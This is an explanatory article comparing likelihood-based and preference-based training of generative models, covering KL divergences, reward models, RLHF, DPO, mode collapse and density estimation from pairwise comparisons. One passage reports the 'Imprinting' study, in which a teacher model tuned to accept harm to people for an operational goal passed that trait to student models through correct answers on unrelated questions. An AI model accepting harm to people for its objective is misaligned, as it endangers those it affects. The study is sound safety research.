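# Preference-based versus likelihood-based training of generative models

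## Two ways to train a generative model

A generative model is a program that represents a probability distribution over some kind of output, such as texts, images or molecules, and makes new outputs by sampling from it. Developers have two main ways to train the model's probabilities. In likelihood training, also called maximum likelihood, they collect samples of the outputs they want and adjust the model to make those samples as probable as possible. The distribution the samples come from, which the model should learn to reproduce, is called the target distribution. In preference training, they let the model produce outputs, ask a rater which of two is better, and adjust the model to produce more outputs like the preferred ones. Developers use both methods to train most chat assistants.

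In a language model the outputs are texts, and the distribution comes in small pieces. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". To generate an answer, the model samples a token, appends it to the text, and repeats until it samples a token that marks the end. Every answer has a definite probability, the product of its tokens' probabilities, even though the model doesn't store a list of answers. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36.

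Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) point out in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that researchers treat a language model as a probability distribution in the early stage of training, but usually as a "policy" in preference training. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. This change in terms makes it easy to forget that preference training also produces a distribution over texts.

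### One prompt, two kinds of data

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a prompt that suits the comparison, in which a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply bluntly tells the user to practice the slides, get some sleep, and stop overthinking. A warmer reply calls the panic a normal reaction, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest.

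For likelihood training, a developer might ask a hundred people to each write a reply. Suppose seventy replies are warm and thirty are blunt. The training data are those hundred replies, with no grades and no examples labeled as bad.

In preference training, the developer draws two replies from the model and shows them to a rater, who picks one. The prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply together form a preference pair. Raters can often pick the better reply even when they could not have written a good one themselves, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. Unlike the hundred texts, the pair also includes an example of what to avoid. However, both replies may be poor, because the label only ranks them against each other.

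### Fitting the samples

Likelihood training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the texts in the data:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

The penalty at each position grows as the probability the model gave to the actual next token shrinks. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and it has no upper limit as the probability nears zero. Texts outside the data do not appear in the formula and lose probability only because the total must stay at one.

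To say how close this brings the model to its target, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of their probability under P divided by their probability under Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q can change its value, so it is not a true distance, and there are two versions of it for a target distribution and a model.

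- Forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), averages over outputs drawn from the target. It is large when the model gives little probability to something the target contains.
- Reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), averages over outputs drawn from the model. It is large when the model often produces something that the target rarely contains.

If the target produces two replies equally often and the model gives one of them 99 percent probability and the other 1 percent, the forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse divergence is 0.64. As the less likely reply's probability under the model falls to zero, the forward divergence grows to infinity, while the reverse rises only to 0.69. If the target is instead split 99 to 1 and the model gives each reply 50 percent, the original values swap, so the forward divergence is 0.64 and the reverse is 1.61.

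Likelihood training minimizes the forward divergence. Lambert shows that this divergence equals the average negative log-likelihood plus a term that depends only on the target, so lowering one lowers the other by the same amount. The developer needs only samples from the target. Minimizing the reverse divergence would require the target's probability for whatever the model writes, and nobody has a formula for how likely people are to write a given paragraph.

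### Scoring the pairs

A preference pair offers no text to copy, so trainers need a rule that connects choices to something they can fit. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every output has a score r and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a reply that scores 2 points higher has an 88 percent chance of being preferred. Conversely, if 70 percent of raters prefer the warm reply, its score must be about 0.85 higher.

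A reward model is a network that learns such scores. Trainers usually take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and reply together. They then minimize a cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The reward model's loss is small when it scores the chosen reply well above the rejected one, and large when it scores them in the wrong order. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen reply leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2 points.

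This step uses maximum likelihood, as likelihood-based training does, but applies it to different data. The fitting procedure makes the raters' observed verdicts as probable as possible, and the texts appear only as the things being judged.

Only differences between scores count, so adding ten points to the score of every reply to the same prompt changes no prediction. A high score means only that a reply is expected to beat others to that prompt, not that it is good, so Zhao advises judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons not used in training. The Bradley–Terry model also rules out cycles in which raters consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Human preferences do contain such cycles, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods by Raheja and Pochhi (2026).

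### From scores to a tuned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two steps. The first is fitting the reward model. In the second, the language model generates replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens in high-scoring replies more likely and those in low-scoring replies less likely. The cycle repeats with new replies each time. These replies are on-policy data, meaning that the model being trained has just produced them.

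The score is not the only thing that counts. RLHF also penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, usually the version that existed before preference training began. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

where the KL weight β sets the price of moving away. The average runs over the model's own replies, which makes this a reverse-type divergence, with the reference model in the target's place. Trainers can estimate it cheaply. For each reply they subtract the log-probability under the reference model from the log-probability under the current one.

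The penalty is used because the reward model is only a proxy for preferences, reliable at best for text like that in its comparisons. Zhao warns that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a few replies that score highly because of the reward model's errors. The ideal result of training with the penalty is the tilted distribution, which is the reference distribution reweighted toward high-reward outputs.

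In practice, the two steps tend to alternate, with new comparisons collected between rounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It adjusts the model to increase the ratio of the chosen output's probability to the rejected output's, compared with the same ratio under the reference model.

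### Where each signal enters

A language model starts with pretraining, which is likelihood training on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in batches. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, uses this example and sorts the stages after pretraining, collectively called post-training, into three "lanes", which are shown in the table.

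| Stage | Data | What training makes more probable | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books, papers, code | The next token of the text | Likelihood |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with chosen example answers | The next token of the answer | Likelihood |
| Preference training (RLHF, DPO) | Pairs of outputs with a preferred one marked | Outputs like the preferred ones | Preference |
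| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Tasks whose answers a program can check | Answers that pass the check | Program's score |

SFT is likelihood-based and uses the same loss as pretraining. Lambert lists only practical differences: trainers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, use smaller batches and change the model in smaller steps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the later training stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training used cross-entropy on tokens for the last part of pretraining and for SFT, then switched to a DPO loss, and then to reinforcement learning on a checking program's score.

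Post-training includes more than preference training, so comparing a base model with the finished assistant does not isolate the effect of preference training. If the assistant's answers are less varied, for example, that difference reflects the combined effect of SFT, preference training and often RLVR. Separating these effects requires intermediate versions of the model. Few companies publish them, which is a good reason to use fully open models for such studies. One such model family is the institute's next, described in *Olmo 3* by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), who released the model at every stage along with its data.

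Their account also gives a sense of proportion. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and code, then 50 or 100 billion more to accustom it to long documents. SFT, DPO and RLVR followed. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, everything before SFT took about 47 days and everything from SFT on about 9. Preference training had only a fraction of those 9 days. (Reinforcement learning has been taking a growing share of computation at the leading companies, but much of that growth is RLVR.)

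The amount of data varies widely between recipes. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe others followed, used roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples and about a million preference pairs.

Real pipelines mix the two approaches in several ways. InstructGPT's training added the pretraining loss to the reinforcement learning step to recover scores on standard language tests that the step had lowered. Even before SFT, Olmo 3's base model was trained on instruction data and worked-out reasoning as well as ordinary documents. Tülu 3's example answers came mostly from other models, including GPT-4o, that had already had preference training. A model that imitates those answers will pick up some of the raters' preferences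 without training on any comparisons. Developers can do something similar on purpose with rejection sampling, where they generate many answers, keep the ones that score best, and run SFT on them. The loss is still pure likelihood, but the selection has changed the distribution that the model learns to match.

Preference data do not always consist of people's ratings of the model's own outputs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the pairs in Olmo 3's DPO stage came from a heuristic, and that GPT-4.1 chose the winners and losers for another 125,000 from the outputs of 23 open models. A further 10,000 pairs covered multi-turn conversations.

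The two signals still contain different information, as the replies to the panicking speaker show. People write warm replies seventy times in a hundred, so a model that matches them will be blunt three times in ten. If a hundred raters compare one warm reply with one blunt one, perhaps seventy will choose the warm reply, but it could as easily be ninety-five, since many people who write bluntly would still rather receive sympathy. That number measures how many raters prefer the warm reply in a direct comparison. Turning it into a rate at which blunt replies should appear requires a further assumption about how raters choose. Dumoulin and colleagues argue that trainers should state that assumption openly, because a wrong one can leave them with a badly tuned model. For both kinds of training, the question is therefore what information the signal gives about which outputs should exist, and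 how often.

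## What fitting to samples captures

In principle, likelihood training settles both matters. The model with the lowest possible loss is the target distribution itself, with every kind of output present at its true frequency. To see why, write p for the target and q for the model. The part of the average loss that training cannot change is the target's entropy H(p), the average of −log p(x), which measures how unpredictable the target's outputs are:

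average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

By Gibbs' inequality, the forward KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

That inequality follows from log z ≤ z − 1, which holds for any positive number z, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over outputs from p turns the left side into −KL(p ‖ q). The right side is then at most zero because the model's probabilities sum to one. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) states the decomposition as an average over prompts, so the best model matches the distribution of replies to each prompt, provided it can represent those distributions.

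Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when the true distribution, and no other, gets the best expected score. Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If a trainer rewarded the model with the plain probability it gave to each of the seventy warm and thirty blunt replies to the panicking speaker, a model that is warm with probability q would receive 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average. This is highest at q = 1, so the best model would never be blunt. The average log loss is lowest at the true frequency, q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. It rises to 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99.

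The Brier score, based on squared differences between probabilities and outcomes, is strictly proper, like the log loss. But *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a proof that the log loss is essentially the only proper rule that is local, meaning it depends only on the probability of the output that occurred. Locality is convenient for scoring whole texts because nobody can list all the alternatives.

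When the text so far leaves it uncertain which of two continuations comes next, the model with the lowest loss also gives each the probability with which it follows such texts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a small calculation to explain why training should bring a model close to this. They multiply the probabilities of all replies that the model rates above some threshold by a common factor, then rescale the total to one. If these replies hold 60 percent of the model's probability but only 50 percent of the target's, a factor slightly below one lowers the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss cannot be improved this way, so the two shares must be equal. This is a weak form of calibration, and it requires only that the model be flexible enough to make the adjustment.

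### Omission costs more than invention

Because of the logarithm, the loss penalizes a model more for leaving out replies that people write than for adding replies that nobody would write. Suppose 1 percent of the replies to some prompt are in Spanish. A model that gives Spanish replies a probability of only 0.01 percent has an extra loss of about 0.04, and the extra loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If a model gives 1 percent of its probability to replies nobody would write and is otherwise accurate, its extra loss is 0.01, and even at 10 percent it is only 0.11.

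Researchers call this behavior mode-covering or mass-covering, where a mode is a peak in the distribution, such as a common type of reply. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) credits it with the broad spread of probability that lets a model produce valid texts it never saw in training. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning diffusion models (generators that start from noise and remove it in steps), adds a guarantee that no mode can fall short of its true probability by more than √(KL/2), where KL is the forward divergence. With a divergence of 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. The guarantee is useful for a reply that makes up 70 percent of the target but almost useless for one that makes up 5 percent, which only the logarithmic penalty keeps the model from dropping.

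The same penalty leads models to give probability to words that never occur in a given context. A finite sample does not show which words are impossible there. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) argues that a model must therefore give some probability to unexpected words in every context, particularly since developers often train for a single pass, in which every update uses new text. One remedy is to exclude the least likely words when sampling.

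A model must hedge when it is too limited to match the target. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, standard in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so a trigram model must give the next word the same probabilities in each. If the sentences are equally common, the loss is lowest at 50/50, and half of the generated endings are wrong. Always writing "her" would produce just as many errors, but the loss would be infinite.

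A model trained on the reverse divergence instead tends to settle on the largest mode and ignore the smaller ones. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) describes this trade-off and notes that both directions are consistent: with enough data and a flexible enough model, each finds the target. The direction matters in practice because real models have limited data and flexibility.

### Measuring variety against the target

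None of this rules out a fine-tuned model that is less varied than its data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, worked out how large the difference can be. They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two outputs drawn independently for the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σ p(x)²

The inverse of the collision probability is the effective number of choices. For example, four equally likely answers have a collision probability of 0.25, so the effective number is four. The collision ratio R = C(q)/C(p) divides the model's collision probability by the target's. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the target, which is mode collapse. A ratio below 1 means that the model is over-dispersed, or more varied than the target.

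Their main result is a bound on the gap:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

A collision involves a pair of outputs, so its probability under the model and under the target can differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Pinsker's inequality limits it to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. That divergence is twice the divergence for a single draw because the two draws are independent, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-draw divergence.

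A fair coin makes a convenient target. The table shows several models of it.

| Model's split | C(q) | Ratio R | Gap from C(p) = 0.50 | KL(p ‖ q) | Bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55/45 | 0.505 | 1.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 70/30 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 90/10 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 99/1 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.48 | 1.61 | 1.27 |

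The 90/10 model has 1.22 effective choices, while the coin has 2. Its gap is 0.32, below the bound of 0.71. The bound is loose in every row, and in the last row it is useless because no gap between two probabilities can exceed 1. But the bound does imply that the gap goes to zero as the divergence does, so a model that is nearly optimal under the log loss cannot be badly collapsed.

The same bound holds if a graded similarity between 0 and 1 replaces exact identity. Long outputs require this change because they almost never repeat word for word. The bound weakens with length because the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at its tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 2, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

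R also measures only the amount of variety. If the target is split 90/10 and the model 10/90, R is exactly 1 even though the model is badly wrong.

The bound limits the size of the gap but not its direction. For that, Skobelev and colleagues consider many training runs, each on fresh samples, and derive the average ratio:

average R = 1 + [variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p(x) b(x)] / C(p)

Here b(x) is the bias, the model's average probability for x minus the target's. The variance term sums how much each probability varies between runs. Variance and squared bias cannot be negative, so both push toward collapse. Suppose a model copies the frequencies in two flips of a fair coin. Half the time both flips land the same way, so the model gives that side 100 percent and has a collision probability of 1. Otherwise its collision probability is 0.5. The average is 0.75, so R = 1.5, even though the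 model has no bias.

The last term, which measures how the bias lines up with the target, can be positive or negative. If the target is split 90/10 and the model is still at 50/50, the squared bias is 0.32 and the alignment term is −0.64. The total is −0.32, and R is 0.61. The model's outputs are too varied because it has not yet learned which output is more common.

### Synthetic languages, surveys and code

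Skobelev and colleagues tested the formula on two artificial languages whose next-token probabilities they could calculate exactly. For each language, they trained 100 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, at each of 100 sample sizes. In one language, the models started from random weights, with probability spread over 1,024 tokens. They ended up more varied than the language when trained on the fewest sequences, but less varied at most of the larger sample sizes. In the other language, the models had first learned to favor 32 common tokens. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, they collided about 4.5 times as often as the target. Variance between runs, rather than a bad starting point, more than accounted for this excess. The alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, where it supplied at most 31 percent of the excess, so most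 of the collapse came from having too little data.

In a test on human data, four instruction-tuned models of at most 4 billion parameters were fine-tuned on answers to the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios of human to model variety between 1.6 and 2.9 on every survey, so their answers were roughly one-third to two-thirds as varied as people's. With more than about 3,000 examples, the ratios for all twelve combinations of model and survey were within 10 percent of 1, and with the full data they were between 0.99 and 1.02.

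The exception is the fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, which started close to 1, rose as high as 2.22 on the General Social Survey after fine-tuning on a small sample, and came back down only with more data. A small SFT set can therefore damage variety that was already about right.

Two further checks support the survey result. The human reference included people whose answers were in the training data, but the final medians were still between 1.01 and 1.05 for respondents held out of training. The models also came to match the human answers themselves, as well as their variety, with the median total variation distance from the human distribution falling from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11.

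The third experiment used CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. Skobelev and colleagues measured similarity by the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into another's. The starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models more varied than human programmers and both Gemma models less varied. Fine-tuning on accepted solutions brought all four closer to 1, to between 0.92 and 1.00. The starting values warrant some caution because the comparison includes only programs that parse as Python, which made up 13.5 percent of one Qwen model's outputs before tuning. The bound also guarantees nothing for outputs as long as programs, so this result is separate evidence rather than a confirmation of the theorem.

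In the survey experiment, the evaluation questions also appeared in training. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested models on new questions in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. They trained each model by minimizing the forward divergence between its answers and those of each demographic group on 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center polls. On questions from other surveys, the distance between model and human answers was 32 to 46 percent smaller than with the best alternative methods, such as describing the group in the prompt. For Llama-3-70B on General Social Survey questions, the distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Two random samples of real respondents differ by about 0.033, so much of the gap remains, but what the models learned extends beyond their training questions.

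### What samples cannot supply

All these guarantees weaken when data are scarce. Suppose an output has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and the training set has 1,000 samples. There is a 90 percent chance that the output never appears in the set. If it doesn't, a model that copies the observed frequencies assigns it zero probability, which makes the forward divergence infinite.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use an example of this kind to argue that the divergence is too harsh a measure of what the model has learned, because the model is missing only one ten-thousandth of the target. They propose measuring the share of the target's outputs that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the target. If that share is small, drawing about N answers from the model and keeping the best one will usually work nearly as well as drawing from the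 target. They prove that maximum likelihood reduces this share without the explicit dependence on text length that affects the divergence, provided the class of models contains the target. In their graph-reasoning experiments, the divergence grew in proportion to length but the share did not. So likelihood training can preserve most kinds of output even where the bound on collisions is no longer informative.

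Facts that follow no pattern are harder to learn. A stranger's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model that hasn't learned the date from its data can only spread probability over the calendar. Kalai and colleagues prove that, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should be expected to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method of estimating the total probability of unseen events from the share of observations that occur only once. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then no longer match the distribution of its data. The model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty, but a user who samples one answer sees only a specific date.

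Even language models much newer than trigram models still make errors because of their limitations. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered either 2 or 3, though the word has only one. The model receives the word as pieces such as "D", "EEP" and "SEE" instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, reliably counted the letters.

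More data and a better model help with these problems, but not with mistakes in the samples. The loss has no term for truth or usefulness, so if one in twenty texts on a subject repeats a popular misconception, the optimal model repeats it one time in twenty.

### When the samples come from another model

In the survey and code experiments, the training data came from the same population used for comparison. Developers of chat assistants often have no such source and train on other models' answers instead, as with Tülu 3, so the distribution of those answers becomes the target. If people are split 50/50 on a question and the teacher model is split 90/10, a student model that reproduces the teacher perfectly has zero divergence from its training data but an R of 1.64 against people, however many samples the teacher supplies.

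*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning model consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The paper links this narrow source to the variety the model lost during SFT, arguing that two teachers cannot represent the range of views that contested questions call for.

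Teachers can also pass on traits that nobody intended. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of an operational goal and one less willing. Both answered the same ordinary science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen trained student models on only the correct answers. They then tested the students on scenarios in which an agent must choose between its objective and human safety. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful option 59 percent of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, and 31 percent after learning from the harm-accepting one. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, where it nearly disappeared for one student.

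Much of the difference came from about 2 percent of the token positions, where the two teachers would have produced different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of the loss reduced the difference by 29 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and by 59 percent for Granite-4.1-8B. Likelihood training fits every token, so checking that the answers are correct does not remove the teacher's other distinguishing traits from them. When Tang and Yen applied preference training afterwards, harm avoidance rose in all the students they tested, but those taught by the harm-accepting model still avoided harm less often than those taught by the original Qwen3-32B.

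## What pairwise comparisons reveal

Unlike written samples, comparisons do not show how often each kind of reply occurs, because the developer chooses which replies the raters see. Suppose 95 of 100 raters pick the warm reply to the panicking speaker over the blunt one. The developer could conclude that the raters have in mind a distribution in which the warm reply is 19 times as probable as the blunt one, or only that the warm reply is better, which does not determine how often a blunt one should appear. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of both, and the two interpretations lead to different models from the same data.

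### Choices in proportion to probability

The first interpretation rests on the Luce choice rule, which comes from the mathematical psychology of the 1950s. It assumes that a person has an implicit preference distribution p* over outputs and chooses between two of them in proportion to their probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = p*(A) / [p*(A) + p*(B)]

Writing each probability as the exponential of a score turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the 2017 paper that launched RLHF justified its formula as a special case of this rule.

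Suppose three replies, A, B and C, have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A rater who follows the Luce rule picks A over B two times in three, A over C six times in seven, and B over C three times in four. A developer who sees only those rates can recover the probabilities. The odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, so the probabilities must be in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, and dividing by ten gives the original distribution. The comparison of A with C is redundant but can be used as a check, since its odds must be 2 × 3 = 6 to 1.

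A reward model trained on these choices would learn the scores 1.79, 1.10 and 0, or the same three numbers plus any constant. Their exponentials are 6, 3 and 1. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that this works in general. If raters follow the Luce rule and every pair of outputs has some chance of coming up for comparison, the reward model with the lowest loss satisfies

exp(r(x)) = constant × p*(x)

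The reward model's loss is the average KL divergence between the raters' choice probabilities and the predicted ones, plus a term that training cannot change. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree on every pair, which requires r(A) − r(B) to equal log p*(A) − log p*(B) for every A and B. So at the minimum, r equals log p* plus a constant.

The unknown constant disappears if the score is the log-probability of a generative model, because a model's probabilities must sum to one. Under these assumptions, fitting the model to comparisons recovers p* without reinforcement learning, just as fitting it to samples from p* would.

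Dumoulin and colleagues tried this on a synthetic rater whose distribution covered the numbers from −10 to 10. It had a narrow peak at −2.5 with 40 percent of the probability and a broader one at 2.5 with 60 percent. They drew 32,768 pairs uniformly from the interval, simulated a Luce choice for each, and trained a small network on the results. When exponentiated and rescaled, the network's scores reproduced both peaks. This confirms that ordinary training can find the minimum in the theorem, but it is not evidence about people, because the simulated rater was built to follow Luce's rule. The experiment also used many comparisons to learn a distribution over a single number.

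### Why the rater's noise matters

Pairwise comparisons can recover the probabilities of replies only because the rater is inconsistent. A rater who always picks the more probable reply ranks A above B and B above C whether their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) proves that a noiseless ranking cannot distinguish between distributions that put the outputs in the same order. The scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model never converge on such data, because widening the gaps between them always lowers the loss.

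How often a noisy rater picks the lower-ranked option shows how large the gap between the options is, but only relative to the amount of noise. The table shows the distributions inferred from the same three choice rates (2/3, 6/7 and 3/4) under different assumptions about how probabilities turn into choices.

| Assumed odds of choosing A over B | Recovered probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| p*(A) / p*(B), the Luce rule | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
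| The square of that ratio | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 |
| The square root of that ratio | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 |

Each row predicts the observed choices perfectly, so collecting more comparisons would not help to decide between them.

Dumoulin and colleagues gather assumptions of this kind into a family they call preference behavior distribution equations. The rater's score for an output is

Ω(x) = f(x) log p*(x) + g(x), with f(x) always positive

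and the chance of preferring A to B is σ(Ω(A) − Ω(B)). The Luce rule sets f to 1 and g to 0, while the other two rows of the table set f to 2 and to ½. DPO also belongs to the family, with the reference model inside g. Their second theorem states that a model trained with the same f and g as the raters recovers p* exactly. If the trainer assumes the wrong f or g, the fit to the comparisons can be just as good and the resulting distribution wrong.

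With text, differences in length can easily cause this. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so a particular long sentence is usually far less probable than a particular short one. This is true even for a writer who produces almost only long sentences, because the probability is spread over so many different ones. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as the implicit distribution of a synthetic rater. Under the plain Luce rule, this rater preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more 97 percent of the time. When they divided each log-probability by the sentence's length, which amounts to setting f to 1/length, the rate fell to 5 percent, much closer to what one would expect of someone who writes long sentences.

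### Density estimation from few comparisons

Later work has turned the first interpretation into a practical method, mostly for a different purpose. Mikkola and colleagues try to learn what an expert believes, for example about the likely settings of a machine, by asking which of two or more options is most probable. Their 2024 method represents the belief as a normalizing flow, a network that transforms simple random noise into samples through reversible steps, so that the probability density of any point can be calculated. They assume that the expert perceives each option's log-density plus some random noise and picks the option with the highest total. The Bradley–Terry model is the case with one particular noise distribution.

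With few comparisons, a flow tends either to concentrate its probability on a few winners or to place it in regions where the expert has judged nothing. To prevent this, Mikkola and colleagues add a term to the training objective that favors high density at the winning points. The term is based on the fact that if the expert picks from a very large set of options spread evenly over the space, and the noise has the right size, the picks are distributed exactly as p*. With only two options at a time, the winners are spread much more evenly than p*. In one bell-shaped example, their density was roughly p* raised to the power 1/5.

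The three replies show the same effect. If every pair of different replies comes up equally often, A makes up 51 percent of the winners, B 36 percent and C 13 percent, which is flatter than the raters' distribution p*. If the pairs are drawn from p* itself, the shares are 70, 26 and 4 percent, which is more peaked. The winning replies are therefore not a sample from p*, and how they differ from it depends on how the pairs are chosen.

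Questions with more options carry more information. On one two-dimensional test distribution with 100 questions, the error fell from 0.70 when each question compared two options to 0.11 when each question ranked ten. The error is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability would have to move to turn the estimate into the target.

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, replaced the rough power law with an exact relation for pairs. For candidates spread evenly over the space and a Bradley–Terry rater, they prove that

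∇ log p*(x) = τ(x) ∇ log w(x)

where w is the density of the winners and ∇ log is the direction and steepness of the fastest rise in log-density. At every point, the two densities rise in the same direction, but at rates that differ by a factor τ(x). This factor varies from place to place, which is why no single power can turn the winners' density into p*. The method trains a diffusion model on the pairs to learn how the winners' density rises, estimates τ from a Bradley–Terry fit, multiplies the two, and generates samples by following the result uphill with some added noise.

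With 1,000 comparisons per dimension, the method had a smaller Wasserstein error than the flow on all eight synthetic targets. The error fell from 1.29 to 0.44 on a pair of two-dimensional crescents, but only from 5.50 to 5.00 on a 16-dimensional bell curve. For targets with more than four dimensions, the experiments needed candidates centered on the target, because nearly all evenly spread pairs would have landed where p* is close to zero. Someone trying to discover an unknown distribution would not know where to center them. The method also requires the rater's noise level as an input, which cannot be determined from the choices alone.

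Both papers include a test with a language model as the expert. In the later one, Claude 3 Haiku answered 220 questions about which of two houses was more typical of California. The recovered distributions of income and rooms per house had shapes similar to those in a real housing dataset. The resemblance is encouraging, but nobody knows the model's actual beliefs, so the recovered distributions can't be compared with them directly.

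### Comparisons added to samples

Comparisons can also refine an estimate based on samples. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies pairs drawn from the target itself, each labeled to show which member the target makes more probable. Suppose the target is a bell curve with a known width and an unknown center. The more probable number is the one nearer the center, so each label shows on which side of the pair's midpoint the center lies. If the numbers are 1 and 4, and 1 is more probable, the center must be below 2.5.

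Each labeled pair rules out values of the mean on one side of the pair's midpoint, and the remaining interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of pairs. Averaging the samples without using the labels gives an error that shrinks only as 1/√n. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a thousand pairs leave an interval about 0.0035 wide, while the average of the same 2,000 numbers has a typical error of 0.022. Jourdan and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate in general.

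Noiseless labels help in this setting, although recovering p* required the Luce rater's noise. They help because the statistician already knows the distribution's shape and lacks only its location, which an ordering can supply. The labels still don't reveal the width, because the number nearer the center is more probable whether the curve is wide or narrow.

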